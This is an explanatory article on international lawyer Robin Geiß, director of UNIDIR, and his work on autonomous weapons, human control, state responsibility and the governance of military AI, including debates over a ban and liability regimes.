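# Robin Geiß on autonomous weapons and military AI

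## Who Robin Geiß is and what the debate is about

Robin Geiß is a German international lawyer and the director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which is based in Geneva and studies weapons and arms control. The UN spells his name Geiss. For more than a decade he has written and spoken about autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. As a scholar he argued that humans must keep the final decision over life and death, and that states must be held responsible for what their autonomous weapons do. He now speaks as a UN official about military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) more broadly.

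Governments have discussed these weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. They disagree about whether the existing law of war deals with them or the world needs a new treaty, and about how much human control the use of force requires. Several of the states that would have to accept new limits are building the weapons.

### From the Red Cross to the UN

Geiß has a doctorate in law from Kiel and a master's degree from New York University. According to the United Nations notice of his appointment, he was a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2004–05 and again from 2007 to 2010. The ICRC's mandate includes promoting international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought. Its lawyers spend much of their time working out what old rules require in new situations, and Geiß later took a similar approach to autonomous weapons.

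He was a professor in Potsdam from 2011 to 2013 and then moved to the University of Glasgow, where he directed the Glasgow Centre for International Law and Security. He also held the Swiss Chair of International Humanitarian Law at the Geneva Academy, a teaching and research centre for the law of war and human rights. He produced his best-known work on autonomous weapons during his Glasgow years, including a 2015 policy study and a 2016 statement to a UN meeting of experts.

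Much of what is recorded about that work's influence comes from the University of Glasgow's *Shaping the global regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a case study submitted to a national research assessment. It credits Geiß with shaping German policy, the ICRC's approach and the investment rules of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Universities write these documents to claim impact, and Glasgow asked for the supporting letters, so the larger claims deserve some skepticism. The case study is more useful as a record of events. The German Foreign Ministry invited Geiß to address the 2016 meeting, commissioned him to edit a collection of the statements, and had the book sent to all 124 states then party to the treaty under which the meeting took place. Germany was then trying to build agreement step by step while keeping the countries that develop such weapons in the talks. Geiß's academic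 work was his own, but he did some of it close to a government that was pursuing this strategy.

Robin Geiß's appointment as director of UNIDIR was announced on 5 February 2021, according to the United Nations' *Robin Geiss* profile. He took up the post that April, and UNIDIR's *Our people* page still lists him as director. He briefed journalists in New York in that role on 20 October 2026.

### Autonomous weapons and the law of war

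An autonomous weapon need not be new or contain AI. The ICRC's October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, explains that a human activates the weapon, and its sensors then detect heat, movement, shape or a radar signal. The weapon strikes when the signal fits a general "target profile", such as the signature of a type of military vehicle.

One good example is the close-in weapon system, a rapid-firing gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. Once the crew switches it on, its radar finds an incoming missile and the gun fires faster than any sailor could aim. An operator watches and can stop it. This use causes little controversy because the target is a missile and civilians are rarely nearby. But the crew does not choose which missile to hit or when to fire, and most of the legal problems with autonomous weapons come from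 that feature when the target is a truck or a person in a town.

The definition excludes much of what the public calls killer robots. A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely is not an autonomous weapon system, and neither is one that only navigates by itself. Decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend possible targets or other actions to a human who decides, are also excluded. But the definition includes some very old weapons. The Glasgow case study, written around 2020, suggested that weapons without any human control might soon enter combat. By the ICRC's account, however, mines that explode on contact are already rudimentary autonomous weapons, and states first restricted naval mines in 1907.

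Humanitarian law has no general rule written for autonomous weapons, but its ordinary rules apply to them. Geiß's arguments draw on four.

Under the rule of **distinction**, the parties to a conflict may attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The parties may not attack soldiers who surrender or whose wounds have left them defenceless. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank nearly always meets that test, but a civilian truck meets it only while soldiers are using it. The ICRC therefore sees less danger in a weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine than in one that targets a model of utility truck, since fleeing civilians may be driving the same model.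 It is even harder for a weapon to tell whether a person is a lawful target, because sensor data may look much the same whether a soldier is putting down a rifle or raising it.

**Proportionality** prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" anticipated. The attacker makes this comparison beforehand, and both sides of it depend on the circumstances. A radar truck may be in an empty field in the morning and beside a clinic in the afternoon, and destroying it may lose nearly all its military value within days.

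The rule on **precautions** requires attackers to do everything feasible to check what they are attacking, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be wrong. The ICRC interprets this to mean that a commander may have to forgo an otherwise lawful autonomous weapon if they could feasibly use another weapon that reduces harm to civilians by letting a human step in before the strike.

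**Weapons review.** Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can only do this if they can predict how the weapon will behave. Software that keeps learning after the review is a particular problem. The ICRC holds that a state must review the weapon again if learning changes how it selects or attacks targets.

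How strictly the first three rules limit commanders depends on when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC says it begins at activation, because humans must make the legal assessment and activation is their last certain chance to make it. On this view, the commander must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, will be lawful. That is manageable for a gun defending a ship at sea for an hour but close to impossible for a swarm of drones over a city for a day, so the ICRC wants tight limits on targets, duration and area. It acknowledges that views differ on what counts as an attack and when one starts. Someone who thinks the attack begins only when a target triggers the sensor has to explain which human judges the legality of the strike at that point.

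The ICRC also takes a side in the political debate. It wants a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Its statement of the four rules is orthodox, but many lawyers and governments would dispute how much it derives from them. Its agreement with Geiß is not fully independent support for his position, because he used to work there and, according to its chief legal officer, quoted in the Glasgow case study, his research informed the ICRC's positions.

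Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties agreed in 2019 that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. They work by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule. Other states can then agree on a rule outside the CCW, as happened with landmines. The CCW states restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, but a large majority of states still found this too weak and banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty in 1997.

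Humanitarian law mostly deals with how a weapon is used once a war is under way, but Geiß has also worked on international security law more broadly. He and Nils Melzer, another former ICRC lawyer, edited the *Oxford Handbook of the International Law of Global Security* (2021), which brings together the many branches of international law that deal with security threats. For a weapons lawyer, thinking about global security means also considering how a weapon affects relations between states, even before anyone fires it. An autonomous weapon might comply with all four rules in every strike and still make war more likely. The UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, of which Geiß is an ex officio member, warned in its 2025 report that states may be quicker to start wars if they can fight without exposing their own soldiers. A weapons review under Article 36 is unlikely to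 identify this danger, because it lies in the decision to go to war.

### UNIDIR and what its director can say

UNIDIR was founded in 1980. It publishes research, trains diplomats, hosts discussions between governments and advises delegations on request. It does not negotiate treaties and has no power to inspect weapons or enforce rules. It works closely with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the part of the UN Secretariat that supports disarmament diplomacy, but is separate from it. The Secretary-General appoints the director, and the Advisory Board also serves as the institute's board of trustees and approves its programme and budget.

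On 26 October 2023, Geiß described UNIDIR to the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, as "an autonomous institution within the United Nations". According to the verbatim record, the United Nations' *First Committee 24th meeting* (2023), he said that voluntary contributions made up more than 90 per cent of its funding and that the UN's regular budget paid for 2 of its 66 posts. Thirty-four donors had given or promised money that year, including China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five permanent members of the Security Council.

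He then thanked the eleven donors whose contributions came without conditions on their use. They included Finland, Hungary, Switzerland and Türkiye, but no permanent member of the Security Council. All five permanent members gave money, but for purposes they had chosen. Geiß told the committee that unconditional funding was in continuous decline and that this was a financial risk. A United Nations report on the institute the following year went further and called the decline a risk to UNIDIR's autonomy.

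The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2025) reports that UNIDIR received a record $13.9 million from 46 donors in 2024. The risk became real in early 2025, when the United States suspended all its funding, then partly reversed the decision. UNIDIR still lost $1.3 million, abolished three posts and cut back its work on biological weapons, although new agreements with the European Union and the United Kingdom made up for the lost money. By then it had 78 posts, but the regular budget still covered only the director's and the executive officer's, and the trustees were told that it would probably stop covering those from 2026. The trustees also worried that a UN reform plan might merge UNIDIR with other research and training bodies, and insisted that it needed to stay autonomous. For 2025, UNIDIR's *Funding and support* page reports $12 million from 44 donors,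 again including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

AI has become a higher priority in UNIDIR's research. In 2023 Geiß said the institute was investing significantly in it. The governance of emerging technology is now one of three main areas in UNIDIR's *Strategic Framework 2026-2030*, alongside arms control and conflict prevention. In June 2026 UNIDIR (2026) presented a permanent Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security.

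All this affects how to read what Geiß says in office. The Glasgow case study names the United States, China and Russia as countries that oppose regulation because they have invested in autonomous weapons. Their positions differ more than that suggests, but all three fund UNIDIR. A director who campaigned for one treaty text would be taking sides among his donors, and could lose the trust that lets rival governments meet at his institute. It would be hard to show that money has changed what he says in his speeches, but he has a clear incentive to stay general. Early in his term, he described the job in an interview with geneve-int.ch's *The Interview*, speaking of "informed, impartial analyses" and calling himself a kind of "chief innovator".

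Geiß has been impartial but still outspoken. "Are we going to let machines target and kill human beings?" he asked at the October 2026 briefing, as reported in Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026). He warned that AI was on its way to "crowding out human decision-making" in war. This is strong language for a UN official, but fairly safe, because Secretary-General António Guterres had long since taken a harder position. Guterres calls machines that can take lives without human control politically unacceptable and morally repugnant, and wants international law to ban them. As a director, Geiß has much less cover on the details that divide states, such as which weapons to prohibit and whether the rules should be binding, so his silence on any of those points today would be little evidence of what he thinks.

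Scholarship under his own name is therefore the best evidence of Geiß's views, though he wrote most of his work on autonomous weapons before 2021. His speeches as director show what he considers urgent and what he is prepared to say for the institution. Studies by UNIDIR's researchers, such as those from the security and technology programme headed by Giacomo Persi Paoli, present the researchers' own conclusions. Geiß sets the institute's direction and raises its money, but he may not agree with everything it publishes.

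## Human control and state responsibility for autonomous weapons

In October 2015 Geiß wrote that humans must keep the final decision over life and death, and urged Germany to work for a ban on weapons that remove that decision from human hands. Six months later he told government experts in Geneva that banning autonomous weapons because of their risks would go too far, and explained how states could be held responsible for the harm these weapons cause. He argued for the two positions on quite different grounds, and reconciling them takes some interpretation.

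### The case for a ban

In *The International-Law Dimension of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a study for the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, Geiß (2015) saw no completely autonomous weapons yet, but he saw militaries moving towards increasing autonomy and wanted international rules for this. According to *Humanity in War*, an article on human control and criminal law, he warned in the study that the law might once again arrive "one war too late".

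Geiß calls some decisions "critical" because they concern important legal interests, in particular the rights to life and physical integrity. He argues that, for legal and ethical reasons, nobody may delegate these decisions to a completely autonomous system, so a human must always have the final decision and control over life and death. He therefore argues that Germany should press for the highest possible degree of human control over critical decisions and for a binding ban on completely autonomous lethal weapons, mainly within the CCW but elsewhere if necessary.

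The ban covers only lethal systems, but the principle behind it also applies to a machine that decides by itself to injure someone, since that is a critical decision too. For all other systems, Geiß asks for the "highest possible" human control, but a military could always reply that very little control was possible in a fast fight.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that forbids delegation. The University of Glasgow credits this study above all with making human dignity a central concern of German policy on autonomous weapons, but Geiß is not alone in making the dignity argument. Perišić (2025), in *Killed by Robot or Human*, calls Christof Heyns, a former UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, its first and loudest advocate. It relies on Kant's idea that every human being has a worth that does not depend on what they do or what others think of them. A soldier who is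 about to shoot may recognise that worth, feel compassion and hold fire, but a machine cannot. It matches sensor data to a profile, which reduces the victim to a data point. Some of the writers Perišić discusses compare the weapon to a mousetrap. According to the dignity argument, the killing is wrong even if the victim was a lawful target and the machine made no mistake.

Writers on autonomous weapons disagree about whose dignity is at stake. One view is that only civilians have a serious claim, because soldiers know what to expect and can usually opt out. Perišić replies that soldiers also have intrinsic worth and are the weaker party when they face a machine. Geiß's argument for a ban needs something like her view, because if dignity protected only civilians, it would be no reason to object to a machine that reliably killed only soldiers.

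The usual objection to the dignity argument is that victims are equally dead whether a person or a machine killed them. Perišić answers that how people die matters in law, and so does even how others treat their bodies afterwards. That is true, but it does not show that being killed by an autonomous weapon is worse than being killed by artillery, where the gunner fires at map coordinates and never sees the victim. Perhaps the difference is that, with artillery, somebody judged the particular strike to be justified and can be asked why. But a commander who activates an autonomous weapon for ten minutes over a small area has made a fairly similar judgement. The dignity argument therefore seems strong against weapons that roam widely for a long time, but a good deal weaker against those limited to a small area and a short time.

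### A defence of the weapons, and a question about the law

Objections based on dignity do have one advantage over the more familiar complaint that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, because better engineering does not answer them. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* therefore advises campaigners to emphasise dignity. It adds that an argument based only on distinction suggests that machines may kill soldiers as long as civilians stay unharmed.

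Defenders have gone further and claimed that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) reports the claim that they could outperform human-operated weapons and cause less collateral harm. Geiß knew of such claims in 2015, since *Humanity in War* cites his study for the idea that learning systems might make wars more humane.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, published in the Texas National Security Review in December 2025, argues that the rule of distinction limits how commanders use weapons and cannot support a blanket ban on a type of weapon. Most autonomous weapons are built to destroy equipment such as tanks or missiles, which mostly requires recognising objects. Soldiers who surrender must show it clearly, and a machine can recognise raised hands. Against fighters without uniforms, a cautious program could treat everyone as a civilian until it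 had conclusive evidence that they were taking part in the fighting.

The article's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians work there among the soldiers, and the building is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A precision bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and guns would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The article concludes that if the commander may lawfully drop the bomb, the rule on precautions requires using the drone instead.

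This is a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons always violate distinction. But the example assumes that the commander knows the error rate, which is hard to know in practice. The article limits the defence to reliable weapons whose effects commanders can reasonably assess.

It also does not address dignity. The cleaner with the mop dies because software classified her as a fighter, and supporters of a ban will say this is exactly the wrong they object to. But the bomb would have killed some of her colleagues who survive. Anyone who holds that machines may never make such decisions has to accept the extra deaths the bomb would cause, or show that cases like this will be rare.

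Geiß and Lahmann (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, ask the more basic question of whether humanitarian law, which was designed to bind humans, is suitable for the conduct of these weapons at all. For instance, somebody has to judge proportionality, and although a machine can run a calculation, it has no duty that it could breach.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that machines have no conduct for the law to govern. They "execute processes" that a human has started, and the law still applies to that human. This is probably right as a matter of legal form. But like the ICRC's view of when an attack begins, it makes the legal assessment depend entirely on what the commander can foresee at the moment of activation.

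### Risk and responsibility

Geiß (2016) also begins with foreseeability in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a short statement to the CCW experts. He argues that the law usually holds people accountable for what they controlled or could foresee. Autonomy reduces both control and foreseeability, so the usual models of accountability work less well as weapons become more autonomous. He sees the same difficulty with self-driving cars.

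Geiß denies that autonomous weapons inevitably create the "accountability gap" that many writers infer, in which nobody is accountable for wrongful harm caused by a weapon. He makes this point especially about states, because governments can close the gap by regulating and by clarifying existing law. He also rejects proposals to make robots legal persons ("e-persons"), because he sees no conceptual barrier to holding a state or a human being accountable for what a robot did.

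Geiß considers individual criminal responsibility the harder problem. One reason, according to *Humanity in War*, is that criminal law may blame the wrong person. The last human involved will normally answer for an unlawful killing, even if a machine selected the information and left that person only seconds to decide. The article therefore argues that courts should require the operator to have had effective control. Geiß's focus on the state avoids some of this unfairness, because a state can be responsible without anyone going to prison.

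States must not field weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and the weapons review is the logical place to start checking for this. But any weapon can fail after a thorough review, and Geiß thinks the danger is higher than usual with autonomous ones. He describes the problem as "predictable unpredictability", meaning that a state knows something might go wrong but cannot know what. He disagrees both with people who conclude that states should ban the weapons and with those who consider any risk left after the review generally acceptable, writing that "both approaches go too far".

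Geiß considers deploying an autonomous weapon a high-risk activity, at least in some settings, though not unlawful in itself. He argues that a state that gains a military advantage from the technology should be responsible when the risk materialises. He bases this more on fairness than on existing law.

Geiß also wants precautions to increase with the risk, from light ones for a robot deployed in a predetermined area without people to very strict ones in a crowded city. The strict ones could include automatic shutdown, real-time monitoring, or programming the robot to double-check a target or shoot only after being shot at. Light precautions are only safe while the area stays empty, so a state that relies on them has to keep checking that it is. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) imagines a military base whose automated gun guards the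 perimeter. Villagers flee towards the base at night, carrying machetes to protect themselves, and the gun identifies them as a threat.

### When nobody was at fault

Geiß illustrates the legal difficulty with a scenario that can be filled in as follows. State A sends an armed robot into a city to fight enemy soldiers. The robot has passed its review and extensive tests, and the commander has done everything the rules require. The robot unexpectedly mistakes some men carrying pipes for a rocket crew and kills six civilians.

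State A is responsible if the killing is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is simple because the commander who decided to deploy the robot is a member of the armed forces, which are an organ of the state. Everything the robot does on the mission is therefore attributable to State A, however autonomous the robot is.

It is harder to say whether there was a breach. A state violates some rules merely by bringing about the forbidden result, but it violates others only through fault, meaning intent, recklessness or negligence. Geiß says it is not fully settled which rules require fault. If the prohibition on attacking civilians does not, State A is responsible for the six deaths. If it does, the claim against State A may fail, because the commander was not at fault and the robot cannot have been, since intent and negligence are human states of mind. The victims'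 families may also be unable to prove what went wrong in the software.

Pacholska examines distinction, the rule that matters most here. Some scholars think a state can breach it without fault, because the treaties mention intent only when they define the corresponding war crime. She finds modest support for the opposite view. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, one of very few bodies to have judged states for violations of humanitarian law, accepted that Eritrean shelling might have destroyed civilian property but looked for evidence of deliberate targeting or other unlawful conduct. The UK High Court said in 2017 that distinction prohibits "intentional attacks against civilians", and Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions. She concludes that the view that an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach the rule is defensible. State A might then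 owe the families nothing under this rule.

Even so, Pacholska argues that military AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility, since the same gap would exist if human sentries had made the mistake. She thinks the state can usually be held responsible through the commander when a weapon fires without any human check. In her example of the military base, there is no breach if sentries confirm the threat, the commander authorises fire and no further precaution was feasible. But if a fully autonomous gun fires on its own, the state has breached the rules on precautions and distinction, because it did not do everything feasible to verify the target. The wrongful act was the commander's decision to use such a weapon.

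That works well for the base, where sentries were available. It is less convincing for State A, whose commander had good test results and every reason to expect lawful strikes. If those results are enough, there is no breach and Geiß's problem remains. If they are never enough, no state may use such a weapon near civilians, which comes close to a ban. Pacholska is right that AI did not create the gap, but AI could make it matter far more, because a state can install the same faulty software in thousands of weapons, while a sentry's mistake is a single event.

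She also thinks it would be unfair to try a commander in a military court for a malfunction in a well-tested weapon. She suggests that future law could treat fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state, so that their conduct would be directly attributable to it. This would spare the commander, but it solves only the problem of attribution, which Geiß already finds easy. If the rule requires fault, a machine still has none, even when it counts as a state agent.

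### Two remedies

Geiß proposes two solutions and would ideally combine them. One is a new liability regime. Under strict liability, State A would be liable for the deaths even without proof of fault. Under presumed liability, it would have to show that it was not at fault, which makes sense because State A, unlike the families, has the robot and its records. Geiß cites the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Space Liability Convention of 1972 as precedents for liability without fault, and mentions that Volvo had pledged to be "fully liable" for accidents caused by its self-driving technology.

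Geiß himself has doubts about strict liability, because it is unclear how such a regime would apply in war to systems that "are by definition designed to cause certain damage". A satellite that falls on a farm is always an accident, but a weapon may be meant to destroy a tank, and humanitarian law even permits some civilian deaths nearby. Strict liability for all civilian harm would make states pay for lawful attacks, but only when they used autonomous weapons. In the command-centre example, the state would be liable for using the drone but not the bomb, even though the bomb kills more people. Limiting strict liability to unlawful harm would bring back the question of whether there was a breach. A workable regime might cover only civilians whom the weapon attacked by mistake, though somebody would still have to establish what the weapon was aiming at.

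Under the other remedy, State A is responsible if it neglected a required precaution, such as installing a shutdown mechanism or monitoring the robot while it was in the city. It is responsible for that failure even if nobody can explain the killing itself. Geiß finds a legal basis in common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to ensure respect for humanitarian law. This creates a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to do what a reasonable actor would do in the circumstances. But with a new technology, nobody knows what is reasonable, and such duties remain "empty shells" until states spell it out. A state that took every precaution would also owe the families nothing under this approach, which is a good reason to want both remedies.

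Due diligence looks like the more promising of the two, because it builds on a duty that states already have. But "the higher the risk, the stricter the obligation" requires a way to measure risk. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues cite Geiß's statement as an example of the risk-management approach and try to provide such a measure by adapting a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The risk depends on the weapon (its payload, range and ability to learn, for example), on who and what is within its reach, on how vulnerable they are, and on safeguards such as geofencing and remote deactivation. Regulators would then combine the likelihood and severity of harm, and consider the quality of the evidence for those estimates. A very unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if it could do almost no damage.

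But a measurement does not settle how much risk is tolerable. Blanchard and colleagues say this depends on a community's "risk appetite", which a forum of many stakeholders should decide. They admit it is hard to say who belongs to the community when the risk is international. This is a serious problem for Geiß's approach too, because the state that deploys the weapon gets the military benefit, while the people most exposed to its mistakes often live in another country and have no say in what counts as reasonable.

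### Does the ban fit the statement?

Geiß did not explain in Geneva how his criticism of a ban fitted with his call for one six months earlier, so any reconciliation is an interpretation. The most plausible one is that he was addressing different reasons for a ban. In 2016 he rejected the argument that states should ban autonomous weapons because of their risks. In 2015 he had argued that some decisions belong to humans, which would hold even for a weapon that carried no unusual risk. One can accept that argument and still think that unpredictability by itself calls for precautions and liability rather than a ban.

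He may also have been discussing different weapons. In 2015 he wanted to ban "completely" autonomous systems and said that none existed. Warships' close-in guns already met the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, so he must have meant something more independent. His 2016 statement covers autonomous weapons in general, including systems with only "some" autonomous capabilities. Germany later supported a similar division. According to SWP's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Germany and France distinguish weapons that select and attack targets within a framework set by humans from fully autonomous lethal weapons, which can also change their own strategic mission and which the two countries want to prohibit.

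This does not remove all the tension. The robot in the 2016 scenario kills people in a complex environment, and no human takes part after the decision to deploy it. If that decision counts as a human's "final decision", the 2015 principle permits a great deal. Otherwise, the robot is the kind of weapon Geiß had wanted to ban. He could reply that in 2016 he was describing existing law, under which deployment is not unlawful in itself, but saying that a ban goes "too far" is a judgement about policy.

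### The influence of this work

In its own case study, the University of Glasgow calls Geiß's research "instrumental" in shaping German policy. The letter it cites, from a former deputy head of arms control at the German Foreign Ministry, says only that Geiß "contributed to informing" the government's position on aspects of a regulatory framework. In November 2017 Germany and France told the CCW that humans should continue to make the ultimate decisions about lethal force. This position matches the 2015 study, but by then many others were calling for the same thing.

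The Red Cross's chief legal officer writes that Geiß's interventions at the CCW helped to move debates about accountability in new directions, especially towards due diligence. Due diligence was the main recommendation of his 2016 statement.

In 2019 Norway's government set up a committee to review the ethical guidelines of its state pension fund, which had about $1 trillion in assets. The committee invited Geiß to brief it on which autonomous weapons should be prohibited. The university says that as a result the fund barred investment in certain deadly autonomous weapons. A member of the fund's Council on Ethics wrote that Geiß's research and briefing had "heavily informed" the definition of the prohibited weapons. The council planned to approach companies that might be developing them, and the fund would exclude those that did not comply.

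## Military AI beyond weapons, nuclear risk and loss of control

Geiß's early work was mostly about autonomous weapons, but he later came to see them as a small part of military AI. In *Introduction to Research Handbook on Warfare and Artificial Intelligence*, Geiß and Lahmann (2024) call lethal autonomous weapons merely "the tip of the iceberg". The general part of this introduction to the nineteen chapters they edited restates an article they published in 2021.

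Their reason is mainly practical. Armed forces already use AI to support decisions on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Battlefield sensors collect more and more data, and people will eventually be unable to analyse it without help. An officer may then order every strike personally and still depend on software for nearly everything they know about the target. A ban on autonomous weapons would not change this dependence.

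### Three ways of sorting military AI

Geiß and Lahmann first sort military AI by application, following a 2019 Red Cross paper. Some of it controls physical hardware, such as a drone that navigates by itself. Some is used in cyber operations, where it can find and exploit software weaknesses or produce disinformation. The rest helps the military make decisions, for instance by recommending whom to attack or detain and where to send troops.

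Geiß and Lahmann also sort systems by degree of human control. Under direct control, a person steers the system constantly, on site or remotely. Under shared control, the system performs some functions alone but needs an operator for others, like a drone that flies itself but cannot engage a target until a person steps in. Under supervisory control, the system does the whole task while a person watches and can take over, which suits the deep sea or space, where signals arrive late. A fully autonomous system works with no one involved. Geiß and Lahmann consider this still rare in robotics but increasingly common in purely virtual settings such as online marketplaces.

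Their last measure is criticality, which is how much a system's decisions matter for a society's values and the rights of the people affected.

Criticality clearly separates a program that recommends targets to a commander from one that predicts when a truck's engine will need repair, while application and control do not. By application, the targeting program belongs under decision-making. The maintenance program is harder to place, but it probably belongs there too, because it concerns hardware without controlling it. Control is shared in both cases, since the software does the analysis and a commander or a mechanic decides what to do about it. Geiß and Lahmann use much the same pair to explain criticality, and conclude that the targeting system needs far more scrutiny before and during use because its mistakes can kill civilians. They place detention, propaganda, surveillance and navigation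 somewhere in between.

Most therefore depends on how critical a system is, but they give no test for this, and criticality depends on the setting as much as on the software. The same maintenance program matters far more when it is used on a missile-warning radar. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace*, a road map by UNIDIR researchers, point out that armed forces need even their administrative software in order to mobilise, which gives an enemy a reason to attack that software.

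The three measures also don't distinguish between kinds of AI. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues that critics of military AI usually criticize "AI" in general, although the word covers many types of system with different limitations. A language model that invents a source and an image classifier that mistakes a bus for a launcher need different safeguards, even if both are under shared control and equally critical.

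### The officer who approves too fast

A more serious gap in the control classes is that they describe what a system requires of its operator, but not whether the operator has the time and information to do it. An officer who receives 240 target recommendations in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each. If the officer approves them all after reading the software's own summary, this still counts as shared control and falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, although the software has in effect chosen the targets.

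This may already have happened. Al Majalla's *Artificial intelligence is rewriting the rules of war and peace* cites an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. The investigation reported that there was "no requirement to thoroughly check why the machine made those choices". Israel's military disputes this and says its analysts must verify targets independently.

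In his handbook chapter, *Employment of AI in Decisions on the Use of Force*, Dominik Steiger finds similar dangers in using AI to decide whether to go to war. People may trust the AI too much, or it may work too quickly for them to monitor. Geiß and Lahmann recognize the general problem, since they want AI to extend people's ability to decide without hampering or replacing it. But checking whether AI has done so would require knowing how long officers had to decide, what evidence they could see, and how often they rejected its advice.

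The same kind of software could protect civilians when there is enough time to use it well. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that it could advise on proportionality by combining data on blast radius, population density and timing, and could propose tactics that put fewer civilians at risk. A commander with an hour to question the result might well make a better decision than one without the software.

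Even a careful commander relies on decisions made by a system's developers. Geiß and Lahmann observe that developers embed ethical and other preferences in a system, sometimes unintentionally, and that these are then "multiplied" in use. For example, a developer has to set how confident a program must be before it labels a person a fighter. With a lower threshold, the program finds more fighters but also mislabels more civilians. Setting the threshold is therefore a moral choice about how much risk civilians should bear, even if it looks like routine tuning. A commander would make that choice for one operation, whereas the developer makes it for every unit that uses the program. Testing for malfunctions would not reveal the problem, because the program is working as designed.

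### The whole life cycle, and the data

The best argument for governing military AI over its whole life cycle is that rules for the battlefield alone come too late if choices made years earlier help determine who dies there. Geiß supported this approach in a lecture at Tsinghua University in Beijing on 30 June 2026. He wanted international law and human control to apply throughout the life cycle of AI systems, according to CISS's *Dr. Robin Geiss Delivers Lecture at Tsinghua Global Vision Lecture* (2026), an account by the university centre that co-hosted him.

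UNIDIR's researchers have done the detailed work on this. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Afina and Persi Paoli (2024) drew on an expert roundtable that UNIDIR convened with Microsoft. They want developers to build in legal and ethical requirements from the start. They also want buyers to check that a new system works with their older equipment, and to keep a backup for anything too critical to fail. They pay special attention to the end of a system's life, which they consider badly neglected. A military with no plan for retiring a system may pass it on, and the next user may not know how past use has affected its behaviour.

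Testing also has to change. Persi Paoli and colleagues explain that militaries traditionally test a prototype and then the finished product, assuming it will keep behaving the same way. An adaptive system needs continuous evaluation because its behavior can change. A system that performed well in a desert may fail in snow, a particular concern when allies share models and training data.

The idea has spread within the UN. In *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025), the UN Secretary-General calls a "whole-of-life approach" critical and cites Afina and Persi Paoli for it. But Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) warns that what governing the life cycle means depends partly on how people understand the term. Engineers mean a sequence of stages from planning to decommissioning, but not everyone uses it that way.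 A duty that applies at every stage may also bind nobody in particular. Afina and Persi Paoli admit that it "remains to be seen" how to turn their approach into rules. Companies are a particular difficulty because they do much of the development, while the state responsibility that Geiß wrote about in 2016 reaches them only indirectly. UNIDIR (2026) has worked with the UN human rights office on voluntary guidelines for these companies.

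Data problems can arise at several of these stages. Persi Paoli and colleagues write that relevant military data is often scarce, incomplete or biased. A surveillance drone trained on data in which most combatants are men may mistake a civilian man for a combatant. A system trained on data from elsewhere may classify people as threats in places where carrying arms is customary, much as the automated gun in Pacholska's example misclassified the villagers' machetes.

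Better data would fix only part of this. Even if most fighters in a conflict are men, that is very weak evidence that a particular man is a fighter, and in case of doubt the law presumes that a person is a civilian. Good data is also hard to get in war. In *Bytes and Battles*, Afina and Grand-Clément (2024) discuss how hard it is to find realistic data for training and testing, and the risk that an enemy will deliberately corrupt it. UNIDIR's summary of *Known Unknowns*, a 2021 study by Arthur Holland Michel, describes the resulting failures as "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Geiß had described nearly the same problem as "predictable unpredictability" five years earlier, but his legal statement lacked the technical explanation that the study gives.

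### The Security Council briefing of October 2024

On 21 October 2024 Geiß briefed the Security Council on how scientific developments might affect peace and security. According to the verbatim record, *Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2024), he began by saying that electric grids took half a century to reach 100 million homes and ChatGPT did the same in two months. The comparison is not quite fair, because the grid needed new wires to every house while ChatGPT used an internet that already existed. It is also little evidence of how fast armies adopt AI, but it does support his more modest conclusion that policymakers have much less time to react than they used to.

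Geiß thought technologies would be most disruptive in combination, and complained that arms control deals with them separately, which makes it hard to analyse them together. Quantum technology was one of his two main examples. He expected that within five to ten years it would defeat traditional encryption, detect objects underground and underwater, and run AI models that today's most powerful computers cannot run.

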